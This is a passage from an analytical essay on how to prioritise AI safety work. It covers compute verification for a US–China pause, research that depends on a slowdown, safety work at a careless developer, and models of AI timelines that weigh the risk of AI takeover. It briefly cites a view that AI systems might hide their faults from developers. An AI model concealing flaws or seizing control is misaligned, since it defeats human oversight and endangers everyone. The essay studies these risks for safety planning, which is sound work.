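Other gaps have little to do with hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what should happen when one side catches the other cheating. It warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may get in the way before technical limits do. Its estimate that inspectors could detect a hidden facility with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips rests on a single analysis, and active concealment has received too little study. Lawyers, diplomats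 and people with experience of intelligence work may be scarcer in this field than engineers.

Plan A depends heavily on how many chips a country could hide. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, reports an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the other 1.5 per cent. If a country could hide several times as many chips, the agreement would provide less time.

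Estimates of how long the equipment would take differ widely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that developing mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years, and that those chips would take another 4 years to become widespread. On that estimate, work that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. According to the paper, governments can impose such mechanisms only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips.

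Astral Codex Ten estimates that technology to monitor data centres would take one to two years to develop. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, concludes that checks on data centres appear possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. The estimates probably differ partly because some devices can be fitted to existing data centres, whereas mechanisms inside chips require new chips. In the scenario, a US president adopts Plan A in 2029. Equipment for existing data centres could be ready by then, but mechanisms inside chips almost certainly would not be.

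Few teams seem to be working on any of this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) called the research nascent. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes a pilot system on one rack of Nvidia chips and a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo would like many more teams to join. It would benefit from more spending on its own speciality, but a few racks are clearly a long way from a system that the US and Chinese governments would both trust in every large data centre.

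An agreement would quickly bring more effort to this work. 80,000 Hours reports that the initial hardware would cost billions of dollars, and governments facing a crisis could pay that. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led to deep and fairly quick international cooperation. A sudden agreement would leave little time for research, so most of the new effort might come after negotiators had chosen their methods.

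Suppose others supply 300 researcher-years before that choice and 3,000 after it, and an extra researcher-year has a 50 per cent chance of being used if there is an agreement. With logarithmic returns, the extra year is worth 0.1 × 0.5 ÷ 300, or 0.00017, if it comes before the choice. Dividing by all 3,300 researcher-years instead would give 0.000015, which is eleven times too low.

Some of the work can be useful without an agreement. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, and Avellar and Grunewald describe ways to check where the chips are, who uses them and for what. These could all be in place within about a year, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that they could later help to monitor an agreement. Suppose such a method has a 30 per cent chance of being used without an agreement, in which case others supply 200 researcher-years and the stakes are a tenth as high.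 This adds 0.00014 to the value of the extra year, nearly doubling it. But an export check has to satisfy only the American government, while a treaty check also has to satisfy China, so a method that works for one may fail for the other.

Verification research could also make an agreement more likely, which the calculation above leaves out. The history of nuclear test bans is evidence both for and against this. According to the national security website War on the Rocks, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year in 1963, but Washington wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections gave the other side opportunities for espionage. The treaty the two governments signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive checks.

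In the nuclear test-ban talks, better seismology might have made inspections less important, but the number each side proposed was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, which no instrument could have settled. If 100 researcher-years of verification research raised the chance of an AI agreement from 10 to 11 per cent, and an agreement lowered the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, the research would remove 0.2 points of risk. A later surge of effort couldn't replace this benefit, because the surge would come only after the agreement. Verification research may therefore be worth more for making an agreement more likely than for the equipment it produces, though the one-point increase is a guess.

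### Alignment research that needs years of slowdown

In the scenario, Plan A delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The United States and China let AI systems improve until the mid-2030s, when the systems match the best human experts. The two countries then pause at that level and use the systems for alignment research. The AI Futures Project describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

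*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a post by thezvi, summarises the scenario's alternatives to Plan A. Under Plan B, the United States sabotages Chinese projects to gain time. Under Plan C, the leading company uses its lead over competitors to work on safety, and under Plan D everyone races. Plan S shuts down frontier development. Research that needs a ten-year slowdown has a good chance of getting one only under Plans A and S. Governments might also build the legal and technical means to halt AI development before deciding whether to use them. That would keep a long slowdown possible, but researchers couldn't count on it.

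Supporters of a halt are open about its drawbacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes the full text of an example agreement, acknowledges that the agreement would give up America's technological lead, risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. It argues that the danger of a race is still greater than these drawbacks.

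An agreement would also have to last, and one with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten. Astral Codex Ten notes that Russia and the United States kept nuclear arms treaties going for decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A details how each government would see the other's computing power and could destroy it, but has no real procedures for joint decisions. Without them, the two governments may quarrel over the first unclear case.

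People who take the danger seriously disagree about how much extra time would help. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would be far too short, because AI systems might hide their faults until it was too late and developers might have to stop and repeat training several times on the way to superintelligence. He doubts even a decade would be enough if humans did all the research, but he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could succeed in a few years. 80,000 Hours reports that he puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 per cent. He thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control under current race conditions.

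Nate Soares of MIRI expects much less from the same decade. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes his view that people who work with AI systems on alignment will probably converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would be that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like current methods, but that people would be unlikely to listen to it. His main hope for Plan A is that it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

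This disagreement can determine which research to choose. Suppose a general project adds the same amount to the log-odds of success with or without a slowdown, while a long project adds to them only if there is a slowdown. With a 12.5 per cent chance of a slowdown, the midpoint of the authors' range, the logistic success curve gives the following break-even points. The success rates are illustrative, though the 85 per cent figure comes from Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15 per cent risk.

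| View of the extra time | Chance of success without a slowdown | Chance of success with a slowdown | Gain in log-odds the long project needs, as a multiple of the general project's |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes a fair chance good | 40% | 85% | 14 |
| It makes a hopeless situation merely bad | 1% | 10% | 1.8 |
| It doesn't help | 1% | 1% | 8 |

On the first view, the long project has to be about 14 times as effective as the general one during a slowdown to be worth choosing, because the slowdown is unlikely and things would probably go well in it anyway. On the second view, it only has to be 1.8 times as effective. A pessimist who believes that time helps therefore has the strongest case for long projects. Even this case weakens if the agreement has only a 35 per cent chance of lasting long enough, because the long project then has to be 3.4 times as effective.

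AI systems would do most of the competing work. Astral Codex Ten describes tens of billions of researcher-years once people can trust the systems to do honest alignment research. Another year of human work on the same problems would then add almost nothing, so human work would matter mainly at the beginning, when someone has to judge whether the first systems can be trusted. If Soares is right, the most valuable human contribution might be a way to recognise a wrong answer that everyone finds convincing.

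A long project doesn't always need an early start. In the scenario, a researcher who starts in 2027 has 13 years before superintelligence arrives, and one who waits for the agreement in 2029 has 11. A project whose stages take 12 years in sequence needs the early start, but a five-year project doesn't. The researcher who waits can spend the two years on work that is useful without a slowdown, and change direction if an agreement becomes likely. Waiting is a mistake if early results would help bring about the agreement, or if nobody could learn the subject quickly enough later.

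### Low-cost measures for a developer with little interest in safety

The opposite approach is to prepare for a world in which nobody slows down. In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research describes an AI company that talks about risk but doesn't take the danger of misaligned AI very seriously, and where only ten staff are really concerned. He argues that AI safety planning focuses too much on responsible companies with a comfortable lead and too little on pessimistic scenarios like this one. He thinks at least some leading companies may well be this careless if advanced AI arrives soon, and that the ten could still reduce the risk substantially if their work used few resources and didn't get in their colleagues' way.

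Here, having few people working on safety is part of the favourable condition. Suppose the most important company has a 60 per cent chance of having 10 safety staff and a 40 per cent chance of having 500. A safety measure that takes little effort to adopt has a 20 per cent chance of being used in the first case. In the second, it has a 10 per cent chance, because a careful company would usually replace it with something stricter. With logarithmic returns, one more year of work on the measure has an expected value of 0.0121, almost all of it from the first case, where the company is careless. Multiplying the average chance of use by the average value of the extra year if the measure is used gives 0.0097, which is about 20 per cent too low. The correlation term is positive even though the efforts are substitutes, because the company is more likely to use the work when few others are doing it.

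Shlegeris draws a similar conclusion about where to work. He usually advises people not to leave a company with very few safety staff, depending on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic because he thinks many people there will try to implement reasonable safety measures, so an extra person adds much less. He says Anthropic may still be a good place to do research that other companies can use. On the illustrative figures, an extra person is equally valuable at either company if the one with 500 safety staff adopts half of that person's work and the one with 10 adopts only 1 per cent.

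The main dispute is whether the company would adopt even that much. One commenter on *Ten people on the inside* thinks Shlegeris greatly overestimates the influence and resources such staff would have. Another argues that practically every useful measure makes someone else's work harder, and that Shlegeris imagines a company far simpler than real ones. Shlegeris suggested that the ten might get 3 per cent of the company's computing power. This critic guessed 0.3 per cent, but thought they could do useful work with that. Commenters also doubted that ten safety researchers would achieve much if they were picked at random rather than for unusual political skill.

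If managers ignore all ten, they will ignore an eleventh, so the small number of staff doesn't show that adding one more would be valuable. It would then be wrong to assume logarithmic returns, and it might be better to assume a threshold, below which extra people achieve nothing and above which each is worth a great deal. Political skill or the support of one senior manager could then matter more than another researcher.

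Shlegeris expects far more people who worry about catastrophe to work outside such a company than inside it, and he wants them to do research that the insiders can use. An outside team's research complements the insiders' work but makes a second outside team less necessary. Lead time is the strictest constraint in this case. The ten insiders could not delay a release, so any work that takes longer to prepare than the company takes to build its next system would go unused.

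The essay also predates the incidents of 2026, after which OpenAI and Anthropic both spent more on security and monitoring. The extra spending makes the scenario less likely at those two companies for now, but it is little evidence of what their competitors would do, or of what either company would do under greater pressure.

### The four cases compared

All percentages in the table are illustrative except the 5 to 20 per cent for a slowdown.

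| | Auditing under law | Verifying an agreement | Research needing a slowdown | Low-cost measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the condition | 85% | 10% | 5–20%, and less for a slowdown that lasts ten years | 60% |
| Chance of use if it holds | 30% | 50% | High if the results come in time and people accept them | 20%, or close to zero if managers ignore the staff |
| Who else would do the work | METR, Redwood Research, government institutes and new auditors | A few teams now, governments after an agreement | AI systems, on an enormous scale | About ten insiders, with help from outside |
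| Substitute or complement | New testing methods are substitutes, common standards are complements | Rival designs are substitutes, missing parts of one design are complements | Mostly substitutes, except for work on whether to trust the AI systems | Mostly substitutes, but complements below a threshold |
| Lead time | About a year for the first audits, with another chance every year | One to eight years, depending on the method | Up to a decade, part of which the slowdown provides | Less than the time to the company's next system |
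| Verdict | Work on standards and on checking auditors before adding another testing method | Start now, preferably on methods that export controls can also use | Wait for signs of an agreement, unless the project needs every available year | Worth preparing for, as few others will |
| Assumption that would change the verdict | Existing methods miss most serious dangers, so that a new one would find what they can't | Governments would refuse an agreement however good the verification, and export controls would need different methods | Success is nearly hopeless without a slowdown and much likelier with one, and the work can't start late | The staff have no influence, so that extra work changes nothing |

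## Safety work aimed at short or long AI timelines

Projects that need neither a law nor a treaty may still need time. A six-year research project achieves little if AI transforms the world in three years. People who work on AI safety call an estimate of when this will happen a timeline. A short timeline is a few years, and a long one is a decade or more.

Researchers have studied timelines more thoroughly than any other case where favourable conditions coincide with more work by other people. If advanced AI arrives later, slow projects have more time to succeed, but more people also have time to join the field. A slow project is therefore most likely to succeed when the field is largest, while people preparing for an early arrival have little time and few colleagues.

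### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt compared safety work for two periods. AI "soon" meant that roughly human-level AI would arrive by about 2035, within twenty years of his writing, and AI "later" meant that it would arrive in the fifty years after that. His direct-value model assumes that a contribution doesn't change how much work other people do:

v(S) / v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

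S stands for soon and L for later. The value of a little extra work is v, the probability of facing the problem is p, the relevance of today's work to it is n, and the total resources it will receive if people face it are r. The ratio of resources is inverted because returns are logarithmic, which makes marginal value proportional to 1/r.

His growth model assumes that work attracts more work. If someone raises the total work ever done on a problem by 1 per cent, the total stays 1 per cent higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, that 1 per cent is worth the same whenever AI arrives, so the future size of the field drops out of the formula. What counts is the work people have already done, h, because a year of work is a larger percentage of a smaller total:

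v(S) / v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute guessed the four ratios.

| Ratio | Guesses | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | Eight guesses, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Past work, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

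With the median guesses, the direct-value model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work for an early arrival is about three times as valuable as extra work for a late one, even though a late arrival is more than four times as likely. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work for a late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable as work for an early one. Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

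The guesses vary so much that they allow almost any conclusion. Combining the lowest guesses in the direct-value model gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. The growth model ranges from 0.17 to 17. If only one guess changes at a time, only the lowest guess for total effort, 1.4, would shift the direct-value result towards later work. The result also depends on the elasticity. With square-root returns instead of logarithmic ones, tenfold effort reduces marginal value by a factor of only 3.2, and the two kinds of work are almost equally valuable.

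Cotton-Barratt thought that neither kind of work was several orders of magnitude better than the other, and that work aimed at a late arrival of AI should mainly try to attract more people. He also saw a slight reason to do more to prepare for an early arrival. People may avoid such work for fear of looking silly, since someone who spends twenty years preparing for an unlikely event will probably seem to have wasted that time.

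These inputs date from 2015. A ratio of 0.22 means about an 18 per cent chance of an early arrival, leaving aside worlds where AI takes longer than seventy years. Ord cites a more recent graph of forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, where the average time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. If early and late arrival were equally likely and the other guesses stayed the same, the direct-value model would give 15 and the growth model 3, so work aimed at early arrival would be worth more under both. But the other guesses are also out of date, because the field has grown and "soon" now covers only the nine years to 2035.

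### What survival is worth on each timeline

Cotton-Barratt's simple models treat averting a catastrophe as equally valuable whenever it happens. Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill drop this assumption in a note published by Forethought in January 2026. They compare timelines in which AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Their main concept is *leverage*, the expected impact of a strategy if a particular timeline turns out to be right. Leverage doesn't include how likely that timeline is, so someone choosing a project must consider that too.

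Let P be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. Let V be the value of the future if humanity avoids one, on a scale from 0 for a takeover to 1 for the best achievable future. Safety work can then have two kinds of impact:

- *Takeover impact* is the increase in P multiplied by V.
- *Trajectory impact* is the increase in V multiplied by P.

Work to prevent a takeover and work to improve the future are complements. Preventing a takeover matters more if the future would otherwise go well, and improving the future matters more if humanity is likely to keep control.

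To estimate V, Taylor and MacAskill each guessed humanity's chance of clearing each of four hurdles, given that it has avoided a takeover and cleared the hurdles in the rows above.

| Hurdle (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people control nearly all resources | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Another catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
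| Too few people in power have good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People lock in bad values, or groups fail to bargain well | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Resulting value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

The future is therefore worth 29 per cent more on Taylor's figures, and 54 per cent more on MacAskill's, if automation comes in 2035 rather than 2027. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill) on the 2027 timeline. MacAskill's estimates are far lower than Taylor's, mainly because he is more pessimistic about the values of people in power, but this pessimism lowers his estimates for both dates by a similar proportion, so it has little effect on the comparison between them.

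The 2027 timeline scores worse mainly because AI might advance so suddenly that a few people could seize power. Taylor puts the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22 per cent on that timeline and 10 per cent on the 2035 one. The 2045 timeline scores worse mainly because China is more likely to lead. Taylor gives China a 10, 30 and 50 per cent chance of a decisive advantage on the three timelines, and thinks that if China gained one, extreme concentration of power would be about as likely as not. On Taylor's stated values, the future is worth 93 per cent more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2045 one; on MacAskill's, it is worth 58 per cent more. But Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the stated 0.14, which would reduce her 93 per cent to about 75 per cent.

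Taylor and MacAskill put little trust in the numbers. Before the exercise, they thought the future would probably go better on longer timelines. Afterwards they wrote that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could make the shortest timeline look best. They put more weight on the need to count the value of survival than on their estimates of it.

### Different advice for researchers and funders

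For work on preventing a takeover, Forethought advises experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately to focus on short timelines. It expects that they can reduce the risk there by enough to outweigh the greater value of survival on a 2035 timeline. It advises funders to focus on timelines closer to 2035, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, which is too short to train researchers or build organisations. Slower progress may also bring a period when funders can buy research labour from AI systems that people can safely control.

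This advice shows why a single measure of neglectedness can mislead. A world where AI arrives in 2027 has little safety work, but it also has too few people for extra money to fund. An extra researcher there may be worth a great deal, while an extra million dollars may be worth very little, even though neglect would normally suggest that extra money is valuable.

Past growth rates are consistent with this. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, the EA Forum version of Forethought's note, cites estimates that the number of people in effective altruism grew by 10 to 20 per cent a year from 2015 to 2020. Committed money grew by 37 per cent a year from 2015 to 2021, or 24 per cent without the fortune from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. The collapse shows that resources may not keep growing until they are needed.

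Forethought tentatively recommends that work to improve the future after a takeover has been avoided focus on the longest timelines, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if timelines are long. It is unsure whether people could improve the future more in those worlds, since they would understand the problems better by then but might have less influence over whoever builds the AI. Many safety researchers now work at or with the leading companies, and they would probably find it harder to reach decision-makers in a government project or in China.

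### Broad timelines and the replies to them

In his EA Forum post *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around one date. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. His example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have a real impact. He sees a one in five chance that transformative AI will come first, so the book keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. Founding a research field or an organisation also takes years, but can produce benefits many times greater than the effort put in.

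Ord acknowledges that the current neglect of safety work can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. In the book example, if this neglect makes work worth three times as much in worlds where AI arrives within five years, those worlds account for 43 per cent of the total value instead of 20, and the book can affect only the other 57 per cent. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for how soon AI might arrive.

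Toby Ord thinks governments and universities should prepare more for transformative AI arriving early. But he suspects that people already working on AI safety may be counting on an early arrival, rather than just preparing in case it happens. In July 2026 he still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the page for an interview with 80,000 Hours.

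One reply on the EA Forum agrees that timelines should be broad, but argues that most people should still focus on short ones. The commenter puts the chance of full automation of AI research at about 25 per cent within two and a half years and 50 per cent within five. They think short timelines offer more leverage, because the field is smaller, the risk is higher, and people can plan for a world much like today's. They also expect work aimed at short timelines to be more useful if AI arrives late than work aimed at long timelines would be if it arrives early. The commenter thinks the best counterargument is that work on improving the future may have more leverage on long timelines, but isn't convinced by it.

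Another commenter denies that the field is well prepared for advanced AI to arrive early. In their view, too many people work on alignment, which is less likely to succeed if AI comes soon, and too few try to delay advanced AI. They add that researchers working on other problems usually assume there will be time to act on their findings. A successful delay would make longer timelines more likely, so comparing leverage between fixed timelines leaves out its value.

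Delaney weighs similar considerations and tentatively recommends acting on roughly 30th-percentile timelines, meaning the date by which one thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that advanced AI will have arrived. That date falls between 2031 and 2038 for Ord. It falls around 2029 for Kokotajlo, who gives AI a 27 per cent chance of matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2028.

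One of Delaney's reasons for favouring short-timeline work is that people can switch to long-timeline work if AI turns out to be slow, but can't recover lost time if it turns out to be fast. Community building is an exception, since nobody can rush it later. One argument for long-timeline work is that many people in the field are young and will have more influence later. Another is that a future US government may be more willing to regulate AI. Delaney also thinks people should specialise, with staff at AI companies focusing more on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they agree on how likely each timeline is.

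Planning around a single percentile is convenient but can hide the value of projects that do well only if timelines are long. *Timelines to what?*, which Levin wrote for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and the EA Forum republished, weights every period instead. Levin starts with AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of when people will make the most important decisions about AI. He then multiplies each period's share by a guess at the leverage in that period and rescales the results to total 100 per cent.

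| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

He applies this to someone considering a master's degree in public policy during 2027 and 2028, which would make their later work 40 per cent more effective until 2036. Without the leverage weights, the total value of their work is slightly higher with the degree, at 63 (1.4 × 45), than without it, at 60 (15 + 45). Applying the weights changes the totals to 61 with the degree and 87 without it, because the student misses the years when their work would have counted most.

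Levin warns that his leverage figures may be totally wrong, since he adapted them from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 staff survey. But the degree is the worse choice at any leverage above 1.2 for the years before 2029, not only at 3. With a leverage of 3, the degree would have to double the person's effectiveness to break even.

### A model of when to spend

The table gives the approximate share of its capital that a funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030, according to Cook and Corlouer's model, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in 2022. The share depends on how hard safety is and on the median date for AGI.

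| Difficulty | AGI around 2030 | AGI around 2040 | AGI around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | Under 10% | Under 10% |

The community was spending at most 3 per cent. Hard problems call for the fastest spending if AGI is near and the slowest if it is far away. A funder with decades left can save until it has enough money to raise the chance of success sharply, but a funder expecting AGI in 2030 can't wait that long.

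Cook and Corlouer also considered planning for AGI to arrive at a different time than one expects. Someone who expects AGI soon might save for a later arrival because success looks hopeless in the near future. In the model, this makes sense only occasionally, when a few decades of preparation would greatly improve the odds, other risks are low, and influence over AI developers either matters little or doesn't become much more expensive. Someone who expects AGI around 2050 might instead spend quickly, which makes sense if research can't replace influence and influence soon fades or becomes expensive.

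The model treats other people's effort mainly as competition for influence. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60 per cent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy only 2 per cent as much. But the model has no separate term for research by outsiders. If outsiders will do most of the research in a world where AI arrives late, and their work can substitute for the research that savings would fund, the model overstates the benefit of saving for that world.

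Its inputs are also out of date. The estimate of available money started from $32.3 billion, more than half of which was the wealth of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. The exchange collapsed within weeks of publication.

### What the disagreement depends on

The growth of the field and the elasticity together determine how much less an extra year of work is worth on a longer timeline. The table below uses Forethought's range for annual growth, 10 to 25 per cent, over the eight years between the 2027 and 2035 timelines. The last two columns show how much more valuable direct work on preventing a takeover would be on the 2027 timeline, after allowing for the greater value of survival in 2035. These figures assume that the work is equally likely to succeed on both timelines.

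| Annual growth | Elasticity | Fall in marginal value over eight years | 2027 advantage (Taylor) | 2027 advantage (MacAskill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.1 times | 0.95 times |
| 10% | 1 | 2.1 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 25% | 0.5 | 2.4 times | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 1 | 6.0 times | 4.6 times | 3.9 times |

Work aimed at short timelines is more valuable in all but one case, but the estimates favour it by assuming that a project is equally likely to succeed on either timeline. If a project is only a quarter as likely to succeed on the short timeline, the advantage almost disappears, even with fast growth and logarithmic returns. The estimates also leave out the probability of each timeline. Someone who thinks 2035 is five times as likely as 2027 should prefer to prepare for 2035 in every row.

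Some people expect much more crowding. On one argument, a world with 20 years left will receive almost a thousand times as much safety work as a world with five. For that to happen, the field would have to grow by about 57 per cent every year for two decades. At 26 per cent, the recent growth rate of technical safety research, the world with 20 years left would receive about 46 times as much. That is still a large difference, and AI researchers could make it far larger, but few fields grow that fast for twenty years.

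The level of risk can matter as much as crowding. Pessimists may see hope only if AI arrives late, but Delaney notes that people who think catastrophe is unlikely will expect most of the danger to come from AI arriving unusually early. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent if AI arrives early and 2 per cent if it arrives late. On the logistic success curve, the same gain in log-odds then prevents about eight times as much risk in the early case. If the risks are instead 99 per cent early and 50 per cent late, it prevents about 25 times as much in the late case.
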